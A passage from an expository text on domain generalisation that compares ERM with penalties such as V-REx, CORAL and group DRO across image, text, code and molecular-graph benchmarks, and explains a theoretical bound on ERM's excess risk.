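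*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with controlled spurious correlations, reports that most standard datasets do not clearly meet the condition. DomainBed's datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, test new domains but not spurious correlations. In FMoW, label proportions differ between Africa and other regions, but the test images come from later years and do not reverse that pattern. Waterbirds and CelebA have spurious correlations but no unseen domains. Colored MNIST has both, but its digits are too simple to represent the backgrounds in real photographs.

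This agrees with the near-zero correlation shifts that Ye and colleagues estimated, and it is a good explanation for the ties on PACS or OfficeHome. It does not explain the results on their versions of CelebA and NICO, which had a spurious feature and a test domain in which that feature stopped working. None of the penalties in the table above beat ERM on either dataset by more than 0.1 points.

Theory offers a more general reason to expect ERM to be hard to beat. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) bounds how much worse ERM is than the best model of its class, on average over a population of domains. With $n$ training domains and $m$ examples in each, the excess risk for typical model classes shrinks as

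$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

ERM therefore approaches the best model in the class as the number of domains grows, without any penalty. The full bound contains the term $2\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of training domains and $\delta$ limits the probability that the bound fails. At $\delta=0.05$, this term is 0.17 for the 243 training cameras of iWildCam. For three training domains, as in PACS, it is 1.57, so the bound guarantees nothing for a loss between 0 and 1. A better method is therefore possible on small benchmarks, but a penalty computed from three domains also rests on very little evidence. The theory also assumes that the test domain comes from the same population as the training domains, which is false for Colored MNIST because its test domain reverses the correlation between colour and label.

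### Text, code and graphs

Most of these experiments use images, but the results on other data are similar. Sener and Koltun's comparison includes two WILDS datasets of text or code. Constrained CORAL was 0.1 points behind ERM on Amazon product reviews and 0.4 points ahead on Py150, which tests code completion.

In a controlled test, Qiao and Low trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to detect toxic comments. They grouped comments by label and by whether they mention Black people, and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. When the four groups served as domains, ERM reached 89.8%, V-REx 89.6% and group DRO 91.9%. In a harder version, they trained the model on only two domains with different shares of the minority groups. ERM reached 69.2%, V-REx 64.5% with a standard error of 4.2, and group DRO 73.3%.

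With a quarter of the labels flipped, V-REx scored 54.9% in the harder version and ERM scored 52.5%, both close to random guessing. These scores come from DistilBERT, which is much smaller than current language models, so they are weak evidence of how the penalties would affect those models.

One task in GOOD, a benchmark for graph data, is to predict a molecule's activity against HIV when the test molecules have core structures absent from training. The leaderboard lists 69.55 for ERM, 69.34 for V-REx and 70.69 for CORAL, with standard deviations above 2. CORAL's 1.1-point lead over ERM is well within that variation.
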